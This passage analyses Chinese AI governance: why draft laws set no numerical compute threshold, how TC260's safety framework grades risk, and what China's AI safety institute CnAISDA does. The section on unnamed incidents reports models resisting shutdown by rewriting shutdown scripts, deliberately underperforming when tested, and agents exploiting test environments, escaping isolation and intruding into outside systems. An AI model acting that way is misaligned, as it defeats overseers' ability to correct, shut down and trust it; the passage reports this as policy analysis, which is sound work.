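Jernite also complained that compute doesn't measure a model's influence on society. A small model with a hundred million users may matter more than a huge one in a laboratory. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), by the law firm Cravath, lists other things a regulator could measure, including benchmark scores, revenue, users, uses and parameters. The Chinese scholars had already put parameters and use in their draft.

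### How the idea reached Chinese drafters

The evidence for how the threshold reached China is circumstantial. Zhang and her co-drafters published their text on 16 March 2024, four and a half months after the US order and three days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. Zhu Yue's Chinese translation of the Act was already available. One of the drafters, Cheng Ying, worked at CAICT, which tracks foreign AI rules as part of its work. The group very likely knew about the thresholds.

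The best clue to the Chinese draft's source is an annex to the EU's AI Act. It lists what the Commission should consider when it designates a model as a systemic risk, including the number of parameters, the training compute and the number of users. The Chinese draft relies on the same three measures. Its drafters more likely took the EU's longer list and left out the numerical threshold than took an American or European threshold and added Chinese concerns about size and reach. But the three measures are obvious enough that the drafters could have chosen them independently.

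Chinese readers who relied on news reports could get the threshold badly wrong. The Chinese technology site Laoyaoba published a translation of the Associated Press story in which the US rule covers models trained on 10²⁶ operations per second (每秒10的26次方浮点运算). The threshold is actually the total number of operations used in training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations per second would take about 100 billion of the Nvidia H100 chips that leading laboratories were using at the time, so no model would have come under the rule.

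The mistake was already in the original American story. ABC News' copy also has "per second", and explains the figure as "100 septillion, calculations each second". *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, a copy on the website of Tulane University's Murphy Institute, has the correct wording, so the agency probably fixed its story after Laoyaoba's translator had picked up the early version. The US order may have caused the confusion, since it also had a threshold for computing clusters that was a speed (10²⁰ operations per second).

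Laoyaoba's translator added some errors. Aguirre had compared AI training to using a calculator "ten trillion times or a hundred trillion times". In Chinese, this became one trillion times or a million trillion times. The Associated Press had also written that China's government "has also looked at" measuring computing power to decide which systems need safeguards. In the translation, the government is "considering" it (也在考虑), which sounds more like a current plan. These errors can't have affected the scholars' draft, which is six months older than the story, and nothing suggests that TC260's drafters relied on the translation.

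Still, a Chinese reader might not notice the slip about speed. The everyday Chinese word for compute, 算力, means "computing power", and official statistics also use it for data centre capacity, measured in operations per second. English has the same ambiguity, which the foreign laws avoid by specifying a cumulative total, but a Chinese threshold with no number or unit leaves it unresolved.

### The two Chinese versions

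Article 50 of the scholars' draft counts a foundation model as "critical AI" once it passes "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use". The draft does not specify the level, or whether a model has to reach it on all three measures or only one.

Clause 5.1 of the English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is vaguer still. It recommends registering "AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and systems used in particular industries. It also recommends that both kinds have safety protection throughout their life cycle, from design to maintenance. The clause doesn't specify who would run the register.

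"Reasoning" may be a mistranslation. The Chinese word, 推理, means reasoning, but engineers also use it for inference, the work a model does when it answers a user. If the drafters meant inference, the clause is about the hardware capacity to train and run AI. If they meant reasoning, the clause combines a measure of hardware with a measure of ability, and a regulator would need some way to test that ability. Under either reading, the clause doesn't use the foreign laws' measure, which is the total number of calculations used to train a model.

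The scholars' draft goes into much more detail about what follows from crossing the line:

| Article | Duties for critical AI | Nearest duty for other AI |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | Build security measures in from the planning stage; prefer trustworthy suppliers; set and audit rules for labelling data | Take suitable security measures; improve training data |
| 52 | Set up a security unit; name a person responsible and publish their contact details | None |
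| 53 | Register within 7 working days of an official notice | Register only where other rules require it |
| 54 | Assess risks every year, fix problems and report to the regulator | Assess risks before launch and after major changes; keep the records |
| 55 | Monitor risks and tell users about them; make human supervision practical | Tell users about possible risks |
| 56 | Keep an emergency plan and report incidents | Report major incidents |
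| 57 | Report a merger, division or dissolution | None |

The threshold would add relatively little, because every developer would have to assess risks before launch and report major incidents, whatever the size of its model. Critical status would mainly add yearly checks, a responsible person and closer contact with the regulator. Article 62 would also allow random inspections, outside audits and emergency drills.

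The duties also have a different purpose from those attached to the foreign thresholds. In the EU, a developer above the line has to test its model adversarially, by trying to make it misbehave, and look for society-wide risks. The assessment in the Chinese draft covers bias, effects on the public interest and on individuals, ethics review, and whether the safeguards are adequate. A developer could meet these requirements without checking whether the model helps someone make a pathogen. The draft puts the largest foundation models in the same category as hospital software and power-grid controls and gives them all the same duties, which suggests that the drafters were thinking more about important systems in general than about new dangers from frontier models.

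### What changed along the way

The most obvious change is that the Chinese draft has no numerical threshold, but the change in who acts first may matter more. In the EU, a developer counts its own compute and must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing that it will. Under the Chinese draft, regulators would identify critical AI, announce the results and notify the companies, which would then have seven days to register. This would give regulators a lot of discretion, and a company planning a training run could not tell whether the extra duties would apply.

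Adding scale of use weakens the threshold as an early warning, because a developer knows a model's compute and parameters before release but not its number of users. If a model has to reach the level on all three measures, no unreleased model could qualify, however large, and a laboratory could use a powerful model internally for months without reaching the threshold. If any one measure is enough, this problem disappears, but a small model with many users would count as critical. That would suit Jernite, who thought models with a larger impact on society should meet a higher standard.

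Adding parameters has an odd effect too. Chinese laboratories have favoured mixture-of-experts models, which have a great many parameters for the compute they need. A line drawn between 405 billion and 671 billion parameters would catch DeepSeek-V3 and miss Llama 3.1, the reverse of what a compute threshold does. (In practice the draft's exemption for open-source AI might let both of them off.)

The Chinese version should be easier to keep up to date, however, because regulators could raise or lower an unpublished threshold without amending the law, whereas the Commission has to adopt a formal legal act to change 10²⁵. It is also less predictable, though. A company could not easily challenge a decision that rested on "a certain level", and two ministries could set different thresholds, because the draft has each ministry supervise AI in its own field.

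### Why there is no number

Chinese writings from the time best support the explanation that Chinese laws normally leave technical figures to regulators. Zhang Linghan (2024), in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》？* ("What kind of AI law does China need?"), argues for a law of general provisions that promotes development, allows for uncertainty about the technology and is filled in gradually. She wants China to borrow "reasonably" from foreign law while responding to local conditions. She is writing about the law as a whole rather than the compute clause, but a drafter with those aims would naturally leave a technical figure to the regulators. Article 61 of the draft has regulators write the grading standards and adjust them as the technology changes.

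China's rules for large platforms are a good precedent. The 2021 data law imposes special duties on platforms with "very many" users but doesn't define the phrase. A 2024 regulation supplied a figure, defining large platforms as those with at least 50 million registered users or 10 million monthly active users. Chinese regulators are quite willing to use numbers, but they tend to put them in lower-ranking texts, sometimes years later.

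The chip shortage is a possible strategic explanation, but it is an outsider's inference. American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so Beijing might not want to treat heavy use of compute as a warning sign, or to publish a threshold that shows how far behind its laboratories are. Chinese authors complain about the shortage but don't connect it with thresholds. TC260's framework lists foreign export restrictions among the risks to AI supply chains, and Zhu and Jiang, engineers at a state research institute, mention limited access to high-end chips as one reason China struggles to meet sudden demand. Moonshot had to stop selling new subscriptions to K3 within days because its computing clusters were close to full.

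The scholars' draft gives this explanation some support. Most of the draft's references to compute are in provisions that promote it by having the state build computing centres, share their capacity and help small companies use them. It would be slightly awkward for the same law to treat a large amount of compute as a danger. But a shortage of chips doesn't rule out a numerical threshold. The drafters could have copied the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations in March 2024, probably without burdening any Chinese company.

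DeepSeek's efficient training cannot explain why the drafters left the figure out, though it is also a popular explanation. DeepSeek released V3 nine months after the scholars' draft and three months after TC260's framework. The argument is that a compute threshold makes little sense for China if DeepSeek can match foreign models with much less compute. That might help explain why regulators have felt no urgency to fill in a figure since V3 came out.

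Secrecy is a possible explanation, but it has the least evidence. A company that reveals its training compute also reveals something about its chips, which could be embarrassing if it obtained some of them in breach of American export controls. Under the draft, regulators would announce which systems were critical, so if the compute threshold were public, each announcement could reveal the minimum compute the system had used. But regulators can keep a company's figures confidential even when the threshold is public, and the draft requires them to protect trade secrets. DeepSeek also published its chip-hours voluntarily.

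Concern about public influence probably explains the reference to scale of use. The CAC already has special rules for online services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and a chatbot with a huge audience worries it even if training took little compute. But the EU's annex also lists the number of users as a criterion, so the drafters could have included it without a specifically Chinese reason. Concern about influence also doesn't explain leaving out a numerical threshold, since regulators can count users at least as easily as they can measure training compute.

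If China passes an AI law with a clause like Article 50, the implementing rules would help decide between these explanations. Publishing a threshold within a few years would suggest ordinary drafting practice. If regulators named critical models one by one and never disclosed a threshold, secrecy and a wish for discretion would become more plausible explanations.

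## How does China's official safety framework grade risk?

TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a general guide to AI risks and how to address them. The first version, from September 2024, had the vague clause about "computing and reasoning capacities" and little else to help a regulator decide which systems need more attention. A year later, TC260 added a rule that grades a system by where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Training compute isn't a factor. The third version, from September 2026, keeps that rule.

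### Three versions in three years

TC260 releases the framework every September, in Chinese and English, during China's National Cybersecurity Week.

| Version | What was new |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Two families of risk: those inherent in the technology and those that come from its use |
| 2.0, September 2025 | A third family, "derivative" risks to society such as job losses; five risk levels; advice for each stage of a system's life; principles for trustworthy AI |
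| 3.0, September 2026 | Sections on AI agents and on robots ("embodied AI"); a risk management framework for agents; boxes describing recent incidents |

The CAC guided all three versions of the framework, but different bodies did the work. TC260 led the first, with suggestions from industry. The national computer emergency centre organised the second. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes that version's acknowledgements as a list of China's main technical institutes and leading laboratories, along with Alibaba and Huawei. The official notice of the third, in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre. The Academy is the CAC's think tank and also compiles the annual reports released at the World Internet Conference.

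The passages on losing control of AI have changed most. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) observed that the first version mentioned AI competing with humans for control only at the end of a long list of more ordinary risks. The second version made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles, and suggested "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It also told developers to keep sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training. Ten months later, in Shanghai, Mindermann made a similar proposal about pandemic-related knowledge, so he was partly recommending what Chinese guidance already contained.

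TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats all of this as a distant possibility. Its preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and questions whether humans can still predict and control how fast and in what direction it develops.

None of the versions is binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a law professor at Zhang Linghan's university, calls the third a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. Sheehan and Singer compare the second version to the voluntary risk management framework from NIST, the American standards institute, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. They have some evidence for this. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and the standards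 on labelling AI content were in force within another nine months.

Sheehan and Singer think the framework is mainly for Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers, even though its English translation makes it look like a diplomatic document. One reason is that TC260 released the second version at a domestic event when it could have waited a week for the UN General Assembly.

### The three factors and the five levels

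Under one clause in the principles of the framework's third version, regulators should grade risk by application scenario, level of intelligence, scale of application "and so on" (等), and then match the safeguards to the grade. The "and so on" allows for other factors, presumably including compute. An appendix sets out the grading principles.

*TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists the framework's five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. The top four are familiar in China from the Emergency Response Law of 2007, which uses the same words (一般, 较大, 重大, 特别重大) to grade disasters and accidents. TC260 seems to have added "low" underneath. The scale is less like the EU's, in which each level corresponds to a legal treatment, from a ban down to no new duties.

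Sheehan and Singer found the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it, so a bank regulator and a health regulator could set different tests for "major" risk.

TC260 has since begun drafting a standard that sets out a common grading method. It invited organisations to help ten days after releasing the second version, and published a draft for comment on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, which is owned by a consultancy that sells compliance advice, a developer or operator would first classify an application by its scenario, its task (such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something) and its capabilities. It would then judge how likely and how severe each harm is, and assign one of the five levels. The strictest result would decide the overall grade.

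The draft replaces scale with task as one of the three factors. Scale presumably still affects the grader's estimate of severity, since a fault that reaches more people does more damage, but the draft gives it less prominence than the framework does.

China Briefing gives the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027 and takes the long consultation as a sign that TC260 expects a lot of input. The year is probably a mistake, since the usual sixty-day comment period for such drafts would end on 13 September 2026.

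The standard would most likely be a recommended one, though China Briefing expects state-owned companies to include it in their tenders. It could also become the basis for licences or filings at the higher levels. In July, TC260 began looking for participants to draft separate documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting.

### A medical agent, graded by hand

Suppose a Chinese company offers an agent that answers patients' questions, renews prescriptions and adjusts doses without a doctor approving each change. It has a million users. The draft standard lists risks in five domains, and a reasonable grader might fill them in like this:

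| Domain | What could go wrong | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An attacker takes over the agent and reaches hospital systems | Considerable |
| Information | The agent leaks medical records | Considerable |
| Physical world | The agent gives many patients the wrong dose | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | Patients stop seeing doctors | Moderate |
| Ethics | Some groups of patients get worse advice | Moderate |

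The strictest level applies, so the agent is a major risk. These levels are illustrative judgements, and the physical one depends heavily on the number of users. Say that a faulty update goes unnoticed for a week, that 1 per cent of users ask about a dose in that time, and that one in a thousand of them dies:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10 deaths

China's 2007 regulation on workplace accidents counts 10 to 29 deaths as a "major" accident, using the same word as TC260. With 100,000 users the same fault would kill one person, which the regulation puts two levels lower. (Applying that regulation to AI is only an analogy, but a health regulator looking for figures might well start there.)

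A test based on training compute would grade the agent differently. If the agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, which was trained with about a third of the compute set as the EU's threshold, it would fall below the threshold. Moving it to Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would put it above the threshold, though patients would be in no more danger. A shopping assistant built on either model would get the same result as the medical agent. The EU would probably cover the medical agent too, but through its rules on medical devices.

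Like the scholars' draft, the Chinese method works less well for an unreleased model. Such a model has no application scenario and no users, so two of the three factors cannot be assessed. This matters for the third version because the incidents its drafters describe in most detail happened during tests, before anyone had graded an application.

### Where Chinese rules do use numbers

Chinese regulators are more precise when they write binding rules. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a rule on emotional AI companions, which took effect on 15 July, according to AI Safety in China. A provider must carry out a security assessment once its service reaches 1,000,000 registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

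These triggers are only a fiftieth and a hundredth of the user numbers that define a large internet platform. The regulators evidently think a chatbot that people become attached to can do harm even with a fairly small audience. User counts are also easier to check than a product's level of intelligence, which a company could dispute for months.

The triggers are still based on user numbers, so they can miss harmful products with fewer users. An AI companion with 90,000 lonely monthly users stays below both thresholds if few other people have registered, however manipulative it is.

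TC260 also sets numerical thresholds for chatbot answers. Its February 2024 technical document on generative AI requires providers to test a model with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of legitimate questions. The legitimate set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The national standard developed from this document, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

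No Chinese rule sets a comparable pass mark for the dangers in the framework's boxes, such as a limit on how often a model may resist shutdown. That may be because regulators care more about content, but content tests are also older and much easier to standardise.

### The unnamed incidents

The first box in the third version describes three kinds of behaviour and attributes them only to "relevant industry reports". It names no company, model or researcher, so any match with a foreign source has to be based on details in the descriptions.

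The drafters write that some models refused an instruction to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish the task. This is very probably an experiment that Palisade Research, an American non-profit, published in May 2025, since the altered script is a distinctive detail. Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the machine would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sometimes rewrote the shutdown script. CAICT's 2026 report covers the same experiment, so the drafters may never have read the original.

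The second kind of behaviour is harder to trace to a source. Some models that recognised a test deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. In December 2024, the British evaluator Apollo Research reported that some models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did something similar. They deliberately got arithmetic answers wrong when they could read that good scores would lead to their losing abilities. Apollo's report is a plausible source, but OpenAI and others have since published similar findings. The source may also be domestic, since the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models for deception in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

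The last item almost certainly refers to OpenAI's accident of July 2026, when its agents escaped the limits of a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's systems. The box describes models that exploit flaws in a test environment to raise their scores, break out of isolation and intrude into real outside systems. According to an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, the UN's scientific panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief. The panel published the brief on 21 September, a week after TC260 released the framework, so the drafters must have relied on earlier accounts.

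Saying "individual models" instead of giving names conveniently spares a Chinese company as well as an American one, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 was among the models that acted outside their test limits that summer. It also makes the incidents look like a problem with the technology in general, which is arguably the more accurate view.

A second box, on cyberattacks, mentions research in which advanced models completed multi-step simulated attacks on their own. Britain's AI Security Institute and several companies run such exercises, and the wording doesn't indicate whose research is meant.

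The framework's list of risks from agents is a better match, though it has no citation. It includes abuse of identity and privileges, hijacked goals, poisoned tools, overloaded resources and polluted memory. All five have close equivalents in the lists of agent threats that OWASP published in 2025. OWASP is an international non-profit, and security engineers around the world use its rankings of software flaws. TC260 had done its own work on agents in the spring, which AI Safety in China reported was focused on near-term problems such as leaks and unauthorised use of tools. OWASP's vocabulary was probably in common use among Chinese engineers by then.

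### Sandboxes and catastrophic risk

The third version has a section on building a "flexible, dynamic, and controllable" regulatory sandbox. The idea came from Britain, but TC260's immediate source was probably Chinese. China's central bank started testing financial technology this way in Beijing at the end of 2019. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies presents the sandbox as an established Chinese practice and says it gives innovators room for 容错纠错 (tolerating and correcting mistakes). The framework contains the same phrase, which the Party has used for years about officials who try something new and fail.

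The drafters write 沙箱 for the regulatory sandbox, which gives companies some leniency, though Chinese lawyers usually write 沙盒. Engineers use 沙箱 for the sealed environment in which they run untrusted software, and models keep breaking out of these environments. The drafters also use the word in this sense in their box on cyberattacks.

The framework's principles also call for research into shared rules for responding to AI's "catastrophic risks". This line has too many possible sources to identify one with confidence. The Bletchley Declaration used the word "catastrophic" in 2023. Another candidate is Zeng Yi's 2025 report for the World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. A third is the International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, where, according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, scientists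 warned that people with limited skills could have some state-level methods of cyberattack within a year. That warning is closer to the framework's passage on attackers who need only type instructions in ordinary language than to the line on catastrophe. The World Internet Conference is the most likely of these sources, because the CAC organises it and also guided the framework, but the match is weak.

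The third version's closest match in wording is to a speech Xi Jinping gave at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". The framework's principle on loss of control lists the same four items in the same order, and both texts then call for strengthening the line of safety and preventing abuse. The translation of the speech is from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence and collected such statements to show that China might agree.

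TC260 had adopted the principle ten months before Xi spoke, so he can't be its source. The drafters later replaced or extended their own wording with his, as Chinese officials generally do. Foreign influence on the idea may have been strong earlier, in the reading and meetings behind the 2025 version or the speech, and this last round of editing would have hidden the evidence of it.

Chinese experts sometimes acknowledge the foreign connection. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote approvingly that the framework's second version brought China closer to international norms, and that its measures on labelling AI content were in line with American and European approaches. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes him on China "responding to consensus concepts" such as trustworthy AI. This agreement between the texts doesn't prove foreign influence, because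 China could have arrived at labelling through its own earlier rules on synthetic media.

### What no foreign text would contain

The third version lists export controls as a safety risk inherent in AI, next to faulty chips and software with back doors. It states that "certain countries" use technological monopolies and unilateral measures to cut off the supply of chips, software, tools and services. The term anquan covers both cyberattacks and the loss of these supplies, which an American risk manager would call a matter of trade policy. For a Chinese hospital whose diagnostic system depends on foreign chips, losing the supply could be as disruptive as a cyberattack.

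The drafters are also unusually hard on closed models, the kind that most leading American companies sell. They object that the developer alone designs the safeguards, which outsiders can't easily audit and users can't adjust. They also criticise open models, because anyone can strip out the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy. Sheehan and Singer say the second version was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open models, though they found its proposed remedy thin. Criticising both kinds lets TC260 warn about the open models that Chinese companies give away without suggesting that American closed models are safer.

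Content control appears throughout the framework's technical sections. When the framework explains how attackers insert malicious instructions into a prompt, the harm it mentions is that the model produces "illegal information" (违法信息), a category that in China includes political material. Foreign laboratories worry about the same attacks mainly because attackers could use them to get help with weapons or crime. The defence is largely the same, so a Chinese company that trains its model to resist these attacks to comply with censorship also gets some protection against those other dangers.

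## What did China make of the foreign AI safety institute?

TC260's framework warns about models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities, but it doesn't assign anyone to test for such behaviour. Britain and the United States gave that job to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Since February 2025, China has had a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which meets foreign institutes on China's behalf but does no testing of its own.

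### The institute abroad

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts the British institute's budget at £50 million a year and its full-time staff at more than 100. The staff test, for example, whether a model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. They also study "safety cases", in which a developer argues step by step that its system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

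Neither government gave its institute the power to make a company hand over a model. The institutes got access through voluntary agreements, such as those the American institute signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. That November the institutes formed an international network, chaired by the United States, that did not include China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes CnAISDA as China's attempt to gain a place in that network.

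The director of the American institute resigned shortly after Donald Trump returned to office. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which kept many of the institute's functions. In September the center published tests of DeepSeek's models and concluded that the models were less capable and less secure than American ones. Some Chinese advisers had hoped for a partner in Washington, but the center was now treating Chinese models as a competitor's products.

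China adopted the word "safety" in CnAISDA's English name just as the countries that first used it for their institutes were dropping it. Britain removed the word from its institute's name within days of CnAISDA's launch, and the international network did the same in December 2025.

### Several bids for one job

The idea of a Chinese institute came up in June 2024 at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed laboratory. Several Chinese panellists, responding to the physicist Max Tegmark, were enthusiastic about the idea. In July the Party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system". The plenum's decision listed this goal with public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, while the official explainer mentioned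 jobs, privacy and "the norms of international relations". Neither text included a commitment to create an institute, but supporters of one could now cite the Party's call for a regulatory system.

Rival bids to become China's AI safety institute followed. Singer and colleagues describe new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng Yi, of the UN's advisory body, had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In September he showed a slide at the UN about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which was roughly equivalent to the foreign institutes. He went on to lead a safety institute for the city of Beijing.

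Elmgren and Guest, two of the three Carnegie authors, had meanwhile looked for Chinese organisations that already did the work of an AI safety institute. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024) sorted that work into technical research, standards and international cooperation. They found that CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI were active in all three. They thought a fourth organisation, Peng Cheng Laboratory, was a less suitable partner for foreigners because of its close links to the Chinese military.

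China therefore had too many candidates, and choosing one as the single agency would have disappointed the others' backers. The Academy of Social Sciences' drafters had faced a similar problem with their proposed national AI office. Singer and colleagues think a coalition let the government leave the choice open.

They also compare the coalition to the institutes in Canada, France and India, which spread the work across existing organisations. These are unlikely to have been the model, because Zeng's slide, with the name that CnAISDA still uses in Chinese, dates from September 2024. Canada launched its institute that November, and France and India announced theirs in January 2025. China probably arrived at this form because of its own institutional rivalries, and the later foreign examples made it easier to present as normal.

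### The advisers and the launch

The advisers behind CnAISDA had foreign contacts and standing at home. Andrew Yao had received a public letter of praise from Xi Jinping. He told the 2024 World AI Conference that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council and chaired the committee that called for AI to stay under human control in its 2021 ethical norms. Zeng had briefed the UN Security Council on AI and warned that it could cause human extinction.

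The fourth, Fu Ying, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who runs a security centre at Tsinghua University. She announced CnAISDA at the Paris summit in February 2025 and described it in a South China Morning Post article as equivalent to other countries' institutes. In the same article she defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness helps people find problems, even if it may make models easier to misuse. Her argument also suits Chinese companies, which release many of the best open models.

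China's official delegation to Paris, led by Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, kept a low profile, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. CnAISDA made its debut at a side event run by two of its backers, Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The two institutes handed out a document with six proposals. It put the UN at the centre of talks on risk and gave national safety institutes the task of sharing good practice. It also called for ways to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, which goes well beyond anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

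The English version says scientists and governments should "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls only for early warning (进行预警) of such systems and does not mention thresholds. Foreign readers could therefore infer a commitment to measurable limits that is absent from the Chinese text. The AI Frontiers article discussed below quotes the English phrase as one of the document's main points.

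CnAISDA has eight founding members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua.

CCID is unlike the group's other members. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty bodies, including the semiconductor industry association, and has an arm that works for the military industry. It had played little part in international AI policy. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial development in a group dominated by people worried about safety.

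### Compared with the British institute

CnAISDA covers only a small part of what the British institute does, but other Chinese organisations do most of the rest:

| | British institute | CnAISDA | Who does it in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Tests frontier models for dangerous abilities | None of its own | CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, Beijing's municipal institute |
| Research | Own technical staff | Presents its members' work | Universities and state laboratories |
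| Standards | Supplies evidence and methods | Holds discussions | TC260 |
| Diplomacy | Member of the international network | Main function | CnAISDA, foreign ministry |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements with developers | None known | CAICT, with companies that volunteer; CAC, through compulsory filing |
| Budget and staff | £50 million a year and over 100 people at the start | None of its own in 2025 | Each organisation's own |
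| Legal power | None at the start | None | CAC and other ministries |

The Chinese state already required companies to file their public chatbots with the CAC, whose officials can test them before launch. The British institute had no such power and had to ask for access to models, which a Chinese safety institute with the CAC's powers could have demanded. But the CAC uses the process mainly to check political content, and the requirement doesn't cover powerful models that companies use only internally.

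CnAISDA most resembles the British institute in its diplomacy, though it has had fewer opportunities for it. In March 2025, a month after CnAISDA's launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing doesn't ban conversation, but a cautious American lawyer might advise against it. Other countries have more freedom to engage. The British institute had approached Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

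### Who tests Chinese models

CAICT has tested AI products for companies since 2018. Its platform is called Fangsheng, after an ancient Chinese standard measure, and companies take part largely so they can show customers a good score. The safety section covers violent content, gender bias and offences against "public order and morality". In 2024 it also included checks for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations" in a model's answers. Elmgren and Guest take these checks as a possible sign of concern about losing control of AI, though a model can talk about its rights without being better able to escape human control.

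CAICT's published results have been narrower than its plans. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks but that it keeps most of the results anonymous. Buyers therefore can't tell which models to avoid, and foreign institutes can't repeat the tests on the same models. According to AI Safety in China, most of the coding models CAICT examined lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

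In February 2026 CAICT introduced a second version of its benchmark, which added tests for deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. These additions bring the benchmark much closer to the British institute's list. But Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* notes that in 2025 CAICT had published results only on hallucinations and the security of coding models, and that the tests it announced for the first half of 2026 again covered only part of the benchmark. CAICT's first results in 2026 were for agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse malicious tasks.

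The Shanghai AI Laboratory is closer to the foreign institutes in method. In 2025 it tested 18 Chinese and foreign models for risks such as self-replication and strategic deception, and ran some of the tests on Inspect, the British institute's free evaluation software. This use of British software by China's leading state laboratory is one of the more concrete examples of borrowing from the foreign institutes. It required no agreement between the governments, because anyone can download Inspect.

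The industry ministry is now building its own benchmark. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under the ministry began recruiting companies and experts on 13 July 2026. Applications were due the next day, so the centre probably already knew whom it wanted. The benchmark will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Automated tools will test models with many unusual inputs, under human supervision.

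Chen presents the project alongside stronger oversight in the United States and Europe, but its contents seem to be domestic in origin. It covers 31 risks in five categories, as does an annex to China's national standard on generative AI, which lists risks from undermining socialist values to discrimination and commercial misconduct. If the centre is using that list, the benchmark will mainly help companies show that they comply with existing content rules. The six things it measures do not include deception or help with weapons, although "value alignment" could be stretched to include deception.

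By late 2026, two organisations under the same ministry, CAICT and the research centre, had separate safety benchmarks finished or under way, and CnAISDA ran neither.

### A face abroad or a foothold at home

CnAISDA seems to serve mainly as China's representative to foreign partners. When the Carnegie study came out, its website was only in English. Singer and colleagues thought the government probably supported it mostly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, an article they published in AI Frontiers later in 2025, reported that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff or budget. Many observers had expected the Third Plenum's "supervision system" to produce an institute that tested models, but the article described what China had created so far as "more of an engagement platform".

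CnAISDA's main events have also had foreigners in the audience. In July 2025 it ran the World AI Conference's first plenary session devoted explicitly to safety, with Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers. Huo Fupeng, of the state planning agency, told the session that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation from an official.

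A year later CnAISDA organised a session in Shanghai. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports more than 70 participants, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. It describes CnAISDA as "representing China", a stronger claim than Huo's. The Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a think tank in the state's foreign-language publishing group, was one of the co-hosts.

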